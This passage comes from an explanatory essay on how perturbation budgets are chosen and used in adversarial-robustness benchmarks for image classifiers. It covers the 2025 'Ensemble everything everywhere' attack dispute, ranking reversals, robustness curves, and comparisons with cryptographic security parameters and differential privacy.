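Every record since 2019 relied on collected or synthetic images from outside the CIFAR-10 training set, and the latest used 300 million synthetic ones. The scores are still well short of the roughly 90% that Bartoldson and colleagues estimate for people.

This table would not be possible if each team had picked its own budget. Even so, seven entries are marked as using 0.031 instead of 8/255, which raises their scores by roughly half a point. One of the seven, TRADES, scores 53.08%, and would fall behind the next entry tested at the full 8/255 if it lost half a point.

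### The 2025 dispute over attacks that exceeded the limit

An agreed limit also makes it possible to refute a claim of robustness. Carlini and colleagues ask attackers to stay within the budget a defense's designers stated. A recent dispute involved an attack that accidentally exceeded that budget.

*Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) proposes a defense that needs no adversarial training. It makes copies of an image at several resolutions, adds random noise to them and feeds them all to one network. Small classifiers make a prediction from each of many inner layers, and a rule called CrossMax combines the predictions so that a few overconfident layers can't dominate the result. The paper reports robust accuracy at 8/255 of 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100.

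In November 2024, four researchers led by Jie Zhang reported an attack that brought the defense's accuracy close to zero. In *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, Fort (2025) reports trying to reproduce this result and finding an error in the code. The attack ran for up to 20 rounds and allowed a change of eight levels in each, but it measured that change from the previous round's result instead of the original image. Fort found total changes of 8, 15.8, 23.6 and 30.5 levels after each of the first four rounds. Twenty rounds could change an image by up to 160 levels, 20 times the limit, and Fort shows one image changed by about 83.

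Zhang agreed with this diagnosis in an email in December 2024, and Florian Tramèr, the senior author, publicly called it "an unfortunate mistake". They then repaired the attack and joined forces with a second group that had been testing the defense independently. Their corrected report, by Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, enforces the limit of eight levels:

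| Attack within 8/255 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| The same, aimed at a copy of the model without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| The same, with gradients averaged over the random noise | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| The same, with further adjustments | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Best of this attack and the second group's | 10.9% | 13.6% |

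The defense lost most of its robustness, although the claim that its accuracy fell to near zero was wrong. The test used 100 images, so sampling error alone is about three points. AutoAttack had overestimated the defense's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about 51 points. RobustBench would not have accepted this defense because it relies on random noise, and the 51-point gap illustrates why RobustBench has that rule.

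Fort measured more than 20% on CIFAR-100 for a stronger version that combines all 54 layers of the network, but calls the figure preliminary. Zhang and colleagues trained their models with the publicly released code, so the two results are for different models and could both be right.

Fort also objects to counting every successful attack as the model's mistake. At a lecture, an audience saw two images altered within the proper limit and chose from a short list of classes. Like the model, most people chose a road for the image that had originally shown a house, and a mountain for the one that had shown the sea. Two selected images are weak evidence, but they are consistent with the deceptive images that Bartoldson and colleagues found at the same budget. Zhang and colleagues report that some of their altered images had acquired recognisable features of another class, while others had not.

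Both sides accepted 8/255 as the limit, so they could settle the main disagreement by measuring the largest change to any pixel value. The argument over DeepSec had been harder to settle because the two sides disagreed about the budget. To prevent similar errors, Zhang and colleagues now save the finished images to disk and check them with a separate program. The MNIST and CIFAR-10 contests had a similar safeguard, since entrants submitted altered images rather than attack code. An attack may still exceed the budget during its search; one attack in the corrected report starts with changes of up to 24 levels and shrinks them to eight by the end.

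### Whether models resist only the budget they trained on

If everyone tests at one budget, researchers have a reason to train at that budget too. Kurakin and colleagues drew their training budgets at random in 2016, because training at a fixed budget gave robustness only at that budget.

Later evidence supports them for training with one-step attacks, which is what they used. Teymourian and colleagues describe a recent example, which they call epsilon overfitting. Networks trained with PGD on photographs usually lose accuracy more gradually as the budget grows. For instance, Shaeiri and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network at 8/255, and its accuracy fell from 53% at that budget to 18% at 16/255.

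In *Optimal Transport as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks*, Bouniot, Audigier and Loesch (2021) compared training budgets by training CIFAR-10 networks at 4 and at 8 levels. They averaged each network's accuracy over all attack budgets up to 16 levels, and again over all budgets up to 30. Their own method, SAT, penalizes a network during training if its outputs for altered images are distributed differently from its outputs for the originals.

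| Method | Training budget | Average accuracy, 0 to 16 levels | Average accuracy, 0 to 30 levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 4 levels | 52.6% | 34.9% |
| PGD training | 8 levels | 52.1% | 36.1% |
| SAT | 4 levels | 54.8% | 36.0% |
| SAT | 8 levels | 56.3% | 41.9% |

Doubling the training budget changed results by about one point for PGD training and up to six points for SAT, so robustness was clearly not limited to a single budget value.

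On MNIST, by contrast, Mądry and colleagues' network, trained at 0.3, fails soon after the attack budget passes 0.3. Risse and colleagues found that accuracy began to fall faster at about 0.1 for models trained at 0.1 on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing. Since this bend in accuracy moved with the training budget, it probably comes from the training rather than the digits. Thresholding would explain it, because a network can set its cutoffs just out of reach of the training attack, and a slightly larger attack then gets past many of them at once. Risse and colleagues point out no such bend for CIFAR-10 or for photographs of traffic signs.

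They warn that a training method could move the nearest misclassified version of each image just beyond the test budget. That would raise the benchmark score without making the model much better at ignoring changes that people ignore. Testing at slightly larger budgets would reveal this.

It is less clear whether random training budgets solve the problem. Bouniot and colleagues also tested a published defense that drew its training budget from between 3 and 13 levels. At 8 levels it reached 32.3%, compared with 46.3% for PGD training at a fixed budget, but it used a different network and training objective. It also seems to be the model that RobustBench lists at 0.28% under AutoAttack. Bouniot and colleagues used only ten steps of PGD, so even the 32.3% reflects the weakness of their attack more than the effect of random budgets.

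### When two defenses change places

Every image has a smallest change that makes a given model misclassify it. Robust accuracy at ε is the share of images for which the size of that change is larger than ε. These sizes can be distributed differently for two models, so which model has the higher robust accuracy can depend on the budget.

Risse and colleagues give an example with two models. The first has half its images very close to an error and the other half far away, while the second has all its images at a medium distance. At a small budget, the second model has 100% robust accuracy and the first has 50%. At twice that budget, the second falls to 0% and the first stays at 50%. Risse and colleagues also prove that for any two finite lists of budgets with no value in common, there are a dataset and two classifiers such that one classifier wins at every budget on the first list and loses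 at every budget on the second.

Real models change places too. Risse and colleagues compared small CIFAR-10 networks from earlier papers:

| Training method | 1/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 62% | 32% | 8% |
| Adversarial training with a penalty for nearby errors (MMR + AT) | 58% | 37% | 16% |
| Training on a provable bound (KW) | 57% | 43% | 27% |
| Penalty for nearby errors under several norms (MMR-UNIV) | 46% | 26% | 9% |

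Adversarial training goes from first place to last. However, these networks had only two convolutional layers, and the last column shows the MMR + AT network's results at four times the 2/255 budget it was trained for.

Bouniot and colleagues provide a cleaner case. They trained two versions of SAT on CIFAR-100 with the same network and a training budget of 8 levels, changing only σ, a setting that affects how the method compares the two sets of outputs. The version with σ = 100 led 47.1% to 42.5% at an attack budget of 2 levels but trailed 24.0% to 28.8% at 8 levels. The order switched at about 5 levels. Researchers have used both 2/255 and 8/255 on small photographs, so someone choosing σ from a single test could pick either version, depending on which budget they used.

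A reversal in ranking matters less if it happens at a budget nobody should use. Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, compared TRADES with PGD training on CIFAR-10. At 8/255, TRADES led 56.8% to 48.3% under the basic iterative attack. It was still ahead at 0.05 (about 13 levels) but behind at 0.15 (about 38 levels). People struggle to recognise many CIFAR-10 images at budgets smaller than 0.15, so the reversal is a poor reason to prefer PGD training.

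Scionis and colleagues looked for ranking reversals among 30 published models, using 1,000 images for each test. Across the budgets they tried, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models moved at least five places under L2, and all ten ImageNet models moved at least two under L∞. At the standard L2 budget of 0.5, a CIFAR-10 network trained for L∞ had 70.3% accuracy and one trained for three norms at once had 58.9%, but the second was more accurate at larger budgets.

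Under L∞, they report only one pair of models whose ranking reverses beyond the standard budget, but their results imply that other L∞ curves cross too. At 8/255, one CIFAR-10 network has 67.9% accuracy and another has 66.7%, yet the second has a larger total area under its curve of accuracy against budget. Its curve must therefore be higher at some other budget. A lead this small at 8/255 is weak evidence that a network is more robust overall.

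### Measures that do not fix a single budget

Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer proposed replacing single scores with the whole curve in *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (2019). Battista Biggio and Fabio Roli, who both worked on *Adversarial Frontiers*, had recommended this in a 2018 review. Biggio's group calls such plots security evaluation curves. The horizontal axis can show any measure of an attack's strength, such as the number of words a spammer changes in a message.

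If one defense's curve lies entirely above another's, the choice of budget doesn't affect their ranking. Scionis and colleagues found such a pair among the CIFAR-10 models under L∞. If the curves cross, the ranking depends on which budgets matter, and deciding that takes evidence about labels or attackers. Curves also take much more computation than a single score. Risse and colleagues checked 22 papers from three major conferences in 2019 and 2020. Twelve reported results at only one budget, and only five covered a wide range.

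The median smallest change reduces the curve to one number. It is the budget at which accuracy falls to 50%. A standard test fixes the budget and reports the accuracy, while the median fixes the accuracy and reports the budget, so both depend on a single point of the curve. They can disagree. Dong and colleagues tested a defense called RSE, which adds random noise inside the network, and a certified model trained for 2/255:

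| Model | Unaltered images | Median smallest change | Accuracy at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSE | 86.1% | 4.6 levels | 23.5% |
| Certified model | 66.3% | 4.1 levels | 34.3% |

RSE starts with higher accuracy but loses it faster as the perturbation grows. It does slightly better on the median and clearly worse at 8/255. The median is the perturbation size at which accuracy falls to 50%, and there is no particular reason to choose 50% over 40% or 70%. The median also doesn't reflect how the model performs on its most vulnerable images.

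The area under the curve uses every budget up to some limit. Each image adds to the area until the budget is large enough for the attack to succeed, so the area under a complete curve equals the average smallest change that fools the model, with images it already misclassifies counted as zero. Szegedy and colleagues reported a similar average in 2013. If the curve stops at a maximum budget, any image that the attack still fails on counts as if its smallest change were equal to that maximum.

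Bouniot and colleagues had to choose this maximum and tried two values. They picked 16 levels because they thought larger changes became visible, and 30 because they thought people could no longer recognise the class beyond that point. They based both judgements on looking at example images. The choice affected which version of SAT came out ahead on CIFAR-10:

| Setting | Average accuracy, 0 to 16 levels | Average accuracy, 0 to 30 levels |
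|---|---|---|
| σ = 100 | 44.4% | 27.1% |
| σ = 0.1 | 39.9% | 28.2% |

For perturbations between 16 and 30 levels, the version with σ = 0.1 averaged about 15% and the other about 7%. Including that range reversed their ranking, even though perturbations that large are easy to see and may alter what people recognise.

Scionis and colleagues avoid choosing a maximum budget. They follow the curves until their attacks have fooled every model on every image, then divide the area under each model's curve by the area for an imaginary defense that uses the most resistant model for each image. They call the result the Defense Optimality Index. The network with 66.7% accuracy at 8/255 ranks first with an index of 87.7%, while the network with 67.9% accuracy gets 83.8%. Adding a model can lower the other models' scores but not change their order, because they all share the same denominator.

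Without a maximum, the index gives full credit for resisting changes so large that people would no longer give the image its original label. The index also depends on the norm and the attacks used. The network that ranks first under L∞ is 16th of 20 under L2. Scionis and colleagues used only gradient attacks with full knowledge of the model, which they warn don't give a faithful result for defenses that hide their gradients.

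## Is the budget like a cryptographic security parameter?

Robustness papers report ε next to the name of a defense, much as cryptography papers report a key length, and the number appears to measure how much protection the defense gives. Cryptographers can say exactly how much protection a longer key adds. Their definition of a security parameter can help us determine whether the same is true of a larger ε.

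### What a security parameter does

An encryption scheme scrambles messages with a secret key, a string of bits. An attacker can always try every key, which takes up to 2^λ attempts if the key has λ bits. Rosulek's *Basing Cryptography on Intractable Computations* calls λ the security parameter and compares it to a knob that users can turn to set security to any level they like.

The formal definition puts one condition on honest users and another on attackers. Honest users must be able to encrypt and decrypt in polynomial time, meaning that their work grows no faster than some fixed power of λ. Any attacker who also runs in polynomial time must have only a negligible chance of success, or a negligible advantage over a coin flip where a coin flip would win half the time. Boneh and Shoup (2017), in *A Graduate Course in Applied Cryptography*, define a function f as negligible if it eventually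 drops below the inverse of every power:

for every c > 0, |f(λ)| < 1/λ^c once λ is large enough

The function 1/2^λ passes this test, but 1/λ^5 fails even though it also shrinks towards zero, because it stays above 1/λ^6. The condition is this strict because attackers can repeat an attack. Repeating it p times multiplies the chance of success by at most p, and a negligible chance multiplied by any polynomial in λ is still negligible.

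Rosulek puts prices on this, using the cloud computing rates of 2018:

| λ | Cost of 2^λ processor cycles |
|---|---|
| 50 | $3.50 |
| 65 | $130,000 |
| 75 | $130 million |
| 85 | $140 billion |
| 99 | $2 quadrillion |

At the same rate, an attack at 128 bits would cost about 10^24 dollars. Each additional bit doubles the attacker's cost, while the user has to store one more bit.

NIST, the US standards agency, rates schemes by strength in its December 2025 draft of *Recommendation for Key Management*. A strength of s bits means that breaking the scheme takes about 2^s operations. For AES, a widely used cipher, the strength equals the key length, which can be 128, 192 or 256 bits. Moving from the shortest key to the longest makes a brute-force search about 3 × 10^38 times longer, while NIST warns users only that performance "may be a little slower". RSA, a public-key system, slows down more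 because it needs a key of 3,072 bits for a strength of 128 and 15,360 bits for 256. With ordinary arithmetic, the slowest RSA operation takes time proportional to the cube of the key length, so this fivefold increase makes it about 125 times slower. That is a real burden for users, but far smaller than the increase in the attacker's work.

A long key does not by itself make a cipher secure. Carlini (2018), in *Recommendations for Evaluating Adversarial Example Defenses*, gives the example of a cipher that shifts every letter 13 places along the alphabet. Shifting 14 places instead would stop the known attack but add no security. Allowing any rearrangement of the alphabet gives 26! keys, or about 2^88, but the cipher is still easy to break because some letters are more common than others. Cryptographers therefore rate a scheme by the best known attack and raise the required strength as attacks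 and computers improve. In 2017, researchers broke SHA-1, a standard hash function, with 2^63 evaluations, which would have cost between $110,000 and $560,000 in rented computing. NIST no longer approves strengths of 80 bits or less for protecting new federal data.

### What happens when ε goes up

| | Security parameter λ | Perturbation budget ε |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of raising it | Multiplies the attacker's work | Allows the attacker more changes |
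| Cost to the defender | Slower encryption | Lower accuracy on unaltered images |
| Upper limit | None in principle | The point where true labels change |
| Attacker's success at a standard value | 2^-128 per guess | At least 26% on CIFAR-10 |
| Limit on the attacker | Computing time | Which images count as attacks |

The first row alone rules out a close match, because a larger ε can only make a given model easier to fool. Gilmer and colleagues call it hardness inversion when published results show a model doing better against a strictly stronger attacker, and they treat it as a sign that the attack got stuck.

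Defenders can increase the budget they use for training, somewhat as cryptographers can lengthen a key. But a longer key doesn't stop a cipher from decrypting messages correctly, while a larger training budget soon makes a network worse at recognising unaltered pictures. In experiments by Shaeiri and colleagues, training at 16/255 instead of 8/255 improved accuracy against attacks at 16/255, but a network trained at 32/255 recognised only a third of unaltered pictures.

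Failure rates are also far higher than in cryptography. An attacker who makes a billion guesses at a 128-bit key succeeds with probability of about 2^-98, while even the network that leads RobustBench on CIFAR-10 misclassifies 26% of images under attack and 6.3% with no attack. Gilmer and colleagues point out that an attacker could exploit those ordinary errors by submitting unaltered images until one is misclassified, which they call the test set attack. Against this network, 36 random images would give the attacker a better than 90% chance of at least one error. Adversarial training usually makes this attack easier because it raises the error on ordinary images.

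Even a very low error rate might not stop an attacker. Gilmer and colleagues cite an experiment on artificial data in which an attacker could reliably find errors in a model that failed on fewer than one in 100 million random inputs. In cryptography, an attacker's chance of success depends on a randomly chosen secret key, and the attacker can't make a weak key more likely. Someone attacking a classifier chooses the input, so they can search for the rare ones that cause errors.

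The missing key may be the main reason ε behaves so differently. Under Kerckhoffs' principle, which Carlini and colleagues apply to machine learning, a system should stay secure even if the attacker knows its whole design. They allow defenders to keep a small secret, as long as it is easy to replace and attackers can't extract it by querying the model. A standard classifier has no such secret, so the attacker knows everything the defender knows, and there is no obvious source for an exponential gap between their workloads.

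Robustness tests don't limit the attacker's effort. According to Carlini, no reasonable threat model lets an attacker compute 100 steps of gradient descent but not 1,000. He reports that his attacks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 have always converged in fewer than 1,000 steps. If one gradient step counts as one operation, 1,000 steps is about 2^10 operations, or 10 bits of security.

This applies only to images that have a misclassified version within the budget. If an image has none, unlimited computing power would not help the attacker. Most encryption doesn't offer protection that strong, since a large enough computer could try every key. A robust accuracy of 74% therefore means that an attacker can break about a quarter of the images with little computation, while most or all of the others have no misclassified version within the budget.

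### First-order attackers and polynomial-time attackers

Mądry and colleagues made their own comparison with cryptography in 2017, but it concerned the attacker's methods rather than ε. For several test images, they started PGD from 100,000 random points within the budget and ran each one until the loss stopped rising. The final losses were close together, with no outliers. They conjectured that no other first-order attack, meaning one that relies only on gradients, would do much better than PGD, so a network that resists PGD should resist all first-order attacks.

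"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" compares its first-order attacker to the polynomially bounded adversary in cryptography. In both cases, researchers claim security only against attackers with realistic computing methods. But the perturbation budget is the same for a first-order attacker as for one with infinite computing power.

The conjecture has held up well on their CIFAR-10 network, whose accuracy is less than two points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD. But first-order methods are a single family of attacks, and an attacker can easily use something else, whereas polynomial time covers every algorithm that anyone could run in practice, including those nobody has invented yet. Schott and colleagues used a gradient-free attack and found the same team's MNIST network much weaker under L2 than it had appeared under PGD.

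Mądry and colleagues chose the narrower class because researchers did not understand the computational complexity of many machine learning problems well enough to use the cryptographers' version. A cryptographer can base a scheme on a problem such as factoring large numbers, which nobody knows how to do efficiently on an ordinary computer, but there was no similar problem on which to base a robust classifier.

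### The budget as a rule of the game

Cryptographers define security through games between a challenger and an attacker. For digital signatures, which prove who wrote a message, the most widely used game dates from 1988, when Goldwasser, Micali and Rivest introduced it, according to Badertscher, Maurer and Tackmann, in *On Composable Security for Digital Signatures*. Cryptography Engineering's *EUF-CMA and SUF-CMA* describes the steps:

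1. The challenger creates a public key and a secret key, and gives the attacker the public one.
2. The attacker asks for signatures on any messages it likes and receives them.
3. The attacker produces a message with a signature. It wins if the signature is valid and the message is not one from step 2.

Without the condition about old messages, anyone could win by handing back a signature they had just received.

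The standard test of a classifier has the same form:

1. The challenger trains a model and gives the attacker its parameters.
2. The challenger draws a test image x with the label y.
3. The attacker produces an image x′. It wins if ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε and the model's answer for x′ is not y.

Here ε is part of the winning condition. Like the rule about old messages, it excludes trivial wins, such as replacing a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog. The best possible attacker's chance of winning is the robust error, which is 100% minus the robust accuracy.

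On this reading, changing ε means choosing a different definition of security. Cryptographers do this too. In a stricter version of the signature game, the attacker also wins by producing a new signature for an old message. A scheme that is secure under the stricter rule is secure under the ordinary one, just as a model that withstands every change at 8/255 withstands every change at 4/255. Designers of payment systems have a concrete reason to want the stricter rule, because ECDSA, a common signature scheme, lets an attacker turn one valid signature into another, and this has caused many problems in Bitcoin. The researchers who settled on 4/255 and 8/255 did not point to a comparable application that needed one value rather than the other.

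The signature rule also fits its purpose better than a limit of ε does, because it excludes only worthless wins. A limit of ε excludes many useful wins, such as shifting a digit by one pixel, and at larger values it counts some false ones, in which the image really has become a different digit.

The image classifier's game has no security parameter λ. A signature scheme is secure if the attacker's chance of winning becomes negligible as λ grows. The classifier's game produces one percentage for one model and doesn't specify what the defender should increase to make the attacker less likely to win.

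### What could drive robust error towards zero

Mądry and colleagues describe the goal as an average loss close to zero under the worst allowed changes, which would make a model perfectly robust within that budget. A counterpart to the security parameter λ would be something that defenders could increase with moderate effort to reach that goal.

Model size doesn't behave like a cryptographic security parameter, although Mądry and colleagues found that a network needs much more capacity to withstand attacks than to classify ordinary images. Making their CIFAR-10 network ten times wider added only about two points of robust accuracy. In the scaling law that Bartoldson and colleagues later fitted, the loss includes a term A/N^α, where N is the number of parameters. This term shrinks only as an inverse power of N, so it isn't negligible by Boneh and Shoup's definition, even ignoring the floor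 that the law puts under the loss. If α were 0.5, for example, each halving of the term would take four times as many parameters, whereas halving a guesser's chance of finding a key takes only one more bit.

More computing power runs into the same formula, because defenders mostly spend it on larger networks and more training images.

The certified radius comes closer. This is the distance from an image within which a proof guarantees that the model's answer stays the same. In randomised smoothing, a common way to obtain it, the defender makes many copies of the image, adds random noise with standard deviation σ to each, and lets the classifier vote on them. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give the L2 radius as

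r = (σ/2) × [ Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂) ]

Here p₁ is a lower bound on the winning class's share of the vote, p₂ is an upper bound on the runner-up's share, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into standard deviations on a bell curve. With σ = 0.5, p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1, the radius is 0.64, slightly more than the standard L2 budget on CIFAR-10.

The defender can increase r by collecting more votes, but the returns shrink quickly. Suppose that every copy gets the same answer and the defender wants 99.9% confidence in the result. The number of copies then sets the largest radius that the vote can support:

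| Noisy copies | Largest radius at σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 1.91 |

A radius of 3 would take about seven billion copies. The defender has to do exponentially more computation here, whereas in cryptography the attacker does. Cullen and colleagues note that running the copies in parallel saves time, though it doesn't reduce the total computation. The defender can also add more noise, which increases the radius in proportion to σ, but noisier pictures are harder to classify, so fewer of them get a certificate.

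### Another ε, with a meaning at every value

Differential privacy, a method for publishing statistics without exposing the people in the data, also has a parameter called ε. Including one person's data can change the probability of any published result by a factor of at most e^ε, so smaller values give more privacy.

Suppose a man has a 1% chance that an insurer will turn him down because of statistics that leave out his data. If the statistics include him, ε limits how much that chance can grow:

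| ε | Factor e^ε | Highest possible chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 1.1% |
| 0.69 (ln 2) | 2 | 2% |
| 4.2 | 67 | 67% |
| 10.61 | About 40,500 | Almost 100% |

People choose the ε in differential privacy about as loosely as the one for images. Cynthia Dwork, who co-invented differential privacy, calls the choice a social question and suggests values such as 0.01, 0.1, ln 2 or ln 3, according to *A Statistical Overview on Data Privacy* (2020). *Differential Privacy* (2014), which proposes an economic method for choosing ε, finds that experiments often use values between 0.01 and 7 with little justification. Dwork and colleagues later asked practitioners about their choice, and some admitted that it was completely arbitrary, according to *On Heuristic Models, Assumptions, and Parameters* (2022).

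Budgets also change under pressure. *Escalation of Commitment* (2024) describes how the US Census Bureau started with a privacy budget of 4.2 for the 2020 census, raised it to 10.61, and settled on 39.91 for individual demographic data after a poor response to its trial releases. ImageNet defenders similarly moved to perturbation budgets that their methods could handle.

Even so, differential privacy has two advantages over perturbation budgets. A publisher can reach any chosen ε by adding enough noise. For a simple count of people, the noise is typically about 1/ε, or ten people at ε = 0.1. The guarantee then covers everyone in the data and doesn't depend on tests with attacks. No known training method lets a defender choose a budget of 8/255 and get a useful classifier that withstands perturbations of that size on every image.

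The other advantage is that each value of ε sets a definite bound, although the bound for a large ε can be nearly worthless. Frank McSherry, another of the inventors, said that "anything much bigger than one is not a very reassuring guarantee". At ε = 39.91, e^ε is about 2 × 10^17, which rules out almost nothing. (The bureau used a variant of the definition, so this figure is only a rough guide.) *A Consensus Privacy Metrics Framework for Synthetic Data* (2025) questions whether any value above zero has a clear interpretation, because the same ε can leave two datasets with different vulnerabilities. That is a fair objection to using ε to estimate risk, but the bound itself holds for any dataset. A budget of 8/255 provides no such bound until someone has tested or certified a particular model.

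### What a certificate is worth in practice

Cullen and colleagues argue that certificates can make a system less secure if people misunderstand them. A certificate gives the distance to the nearest image that would get a different answer. It doesn't show that the current answer is right, or that nobody has tampered with the image. If an attack has already pushed an image well into the wrong class, the model can certify the wrong answer.

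They illustrate this with a classifier that ignores its input and returns one class 75% of the time and a second class the rest of the time. The formula gives every image a certified radius of 0.67σ, although the classifier is useless. Certificates may even help attackers, who can skip the nearby images that a certificate rules out. Cullen and colleagues therefore want only trusted users to see certificates. A security parameter doesn't need to be secret, and Boneh and Shoup assume that the adversary knows it.

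Carlini and colleagues had argued in 2019 that the proofs for these defenses don't extend to new images, so the defenses are not provably correct in the way that some cryptographic algorithms are. Randomised smoothing can certify a new image, but the certificate doesn't prove that the model's answer is right.

A certificate is more useful if the attacker has to stay within ε. Suppose a model receives an altered image and certifies that its answer stays the same within a radius of at least ε. The original image lies within that radius, so the model would have given it the same answer. If that answer is wrong, the attack didn't cause the error. Cullen and colleagues accept that certificates keep the answer constant against an attacker with a known limit. The value of certificates as a defense therefore depends on whether real attackers have such a limit.

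### Do failures at small budgets matter to real attackers?

Gilmer and colleagues think few real attackers need to keep their changes small. They examined more than fifty papers on defenses and found that all of them used nearly the same rules, in which the attacker receives a random image and may change it only within a norm limit. They argue that raising ε doesn't make the rules more realistic, because among images at the same distance from an original, some have obvious changes and others have changes that take a long time to spot.

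To show what a less restricted attacker could do, they tested the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, which kept 88% accuracy within a budget of 0.3. One attack could change background pixels by any amount, but only those more than two pixels from the ink. People could still read the digits, but the network's accuracy fell to 0%. Another attack drew a line across the digit at a random angle. It required no knowledge of the network and took a median of six attempts to cause an error.

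Carlini and colleagues' 2019 paper defends norm limits because a precise rule makes claims testable, and because a model that fails within the limit will almost certainly fail in realistic settings. Ian Goodfellow co-wrote both this paper and the 2018 one, so the dispute is not between separate camps. The 2018 paper explains that he and his co-authors had originally intended norm limits as an easy-to-evaluate toy problem. They hoped that solutions would carry over to other problems, but this didn't seem to happen.

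A model that fails at a small budget will also fail in a real setting if the attacker there can make every change the budget allows and can find the harmful ones. Someone who uploads a pirated video meets the first condition because they control every pixel. A thief who holds a printed face up to a stolen phone does not, because the camera and the lighting also affect the pixel values.

Harmful changes are harder to find without access to the model, but the NIPS 2017 contest suggests that attackers can sometimes find them anyway. The most damaging attack cut the winning defense's accuracy to 11.8% without any access to that defense.

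The argument may also be true for an uninteresting reason. An attacker who can submit any image can use the test set attack or draw lines, and probably defeats nearly every current model, whatever its robust accuracy. If almost all models fail this way, learning that one also fails at 8/255 hardly changes the prediction that it will fail. A more useful claim would be that raising a model's robust accuracy makes realistic attacks fail more often. The two attacks on MNIST are evidence against that claim, and Carlini and colleagues don't make it.

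Some attackers may still stay within the limit, and then the question is how common they have to be. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a calculation for the logit pairing model of Kannan and colleagues, which beats an undefended network only if such attackers supply at least 7.1% of the inputs. The same calculation works for the CIFAR-10 networks of Mądry and colleagues. If a share p of inputs are attacks within eight levels, the expected accuracies are

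ordinary training: 95.2% × (1 − p) + 3.5% × p

PGD training: 87.3% × (1 − p) + 45.8% × p

These are equal when p is about 16%, so adversarial training reduces total errors only if more than about one input in six is an attack of this kind. The calculation treats all errors as equally harmful. Elsewhere in the 2018 paper, Goodfellow objects that attackers can find some errors easily, repeat them and reuse them against other models. A defender with a lot to lose from such an error might accept the lower accuracy even if attacks are rare.

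That decision requires some knowledge of the attacker, and both papers ask researchers to supply it. Gilmer and colleagues want each security paper to name at least one real system that its rules describe. Carlini and colleagues tell researchers to justify any norm bound they place on the adversary, and they include unjustified bounds in a checklist of flaws that can completely invalidate a claim of robustness. A paper that uses 8/255 only because earlier papers did has not met that requirement.
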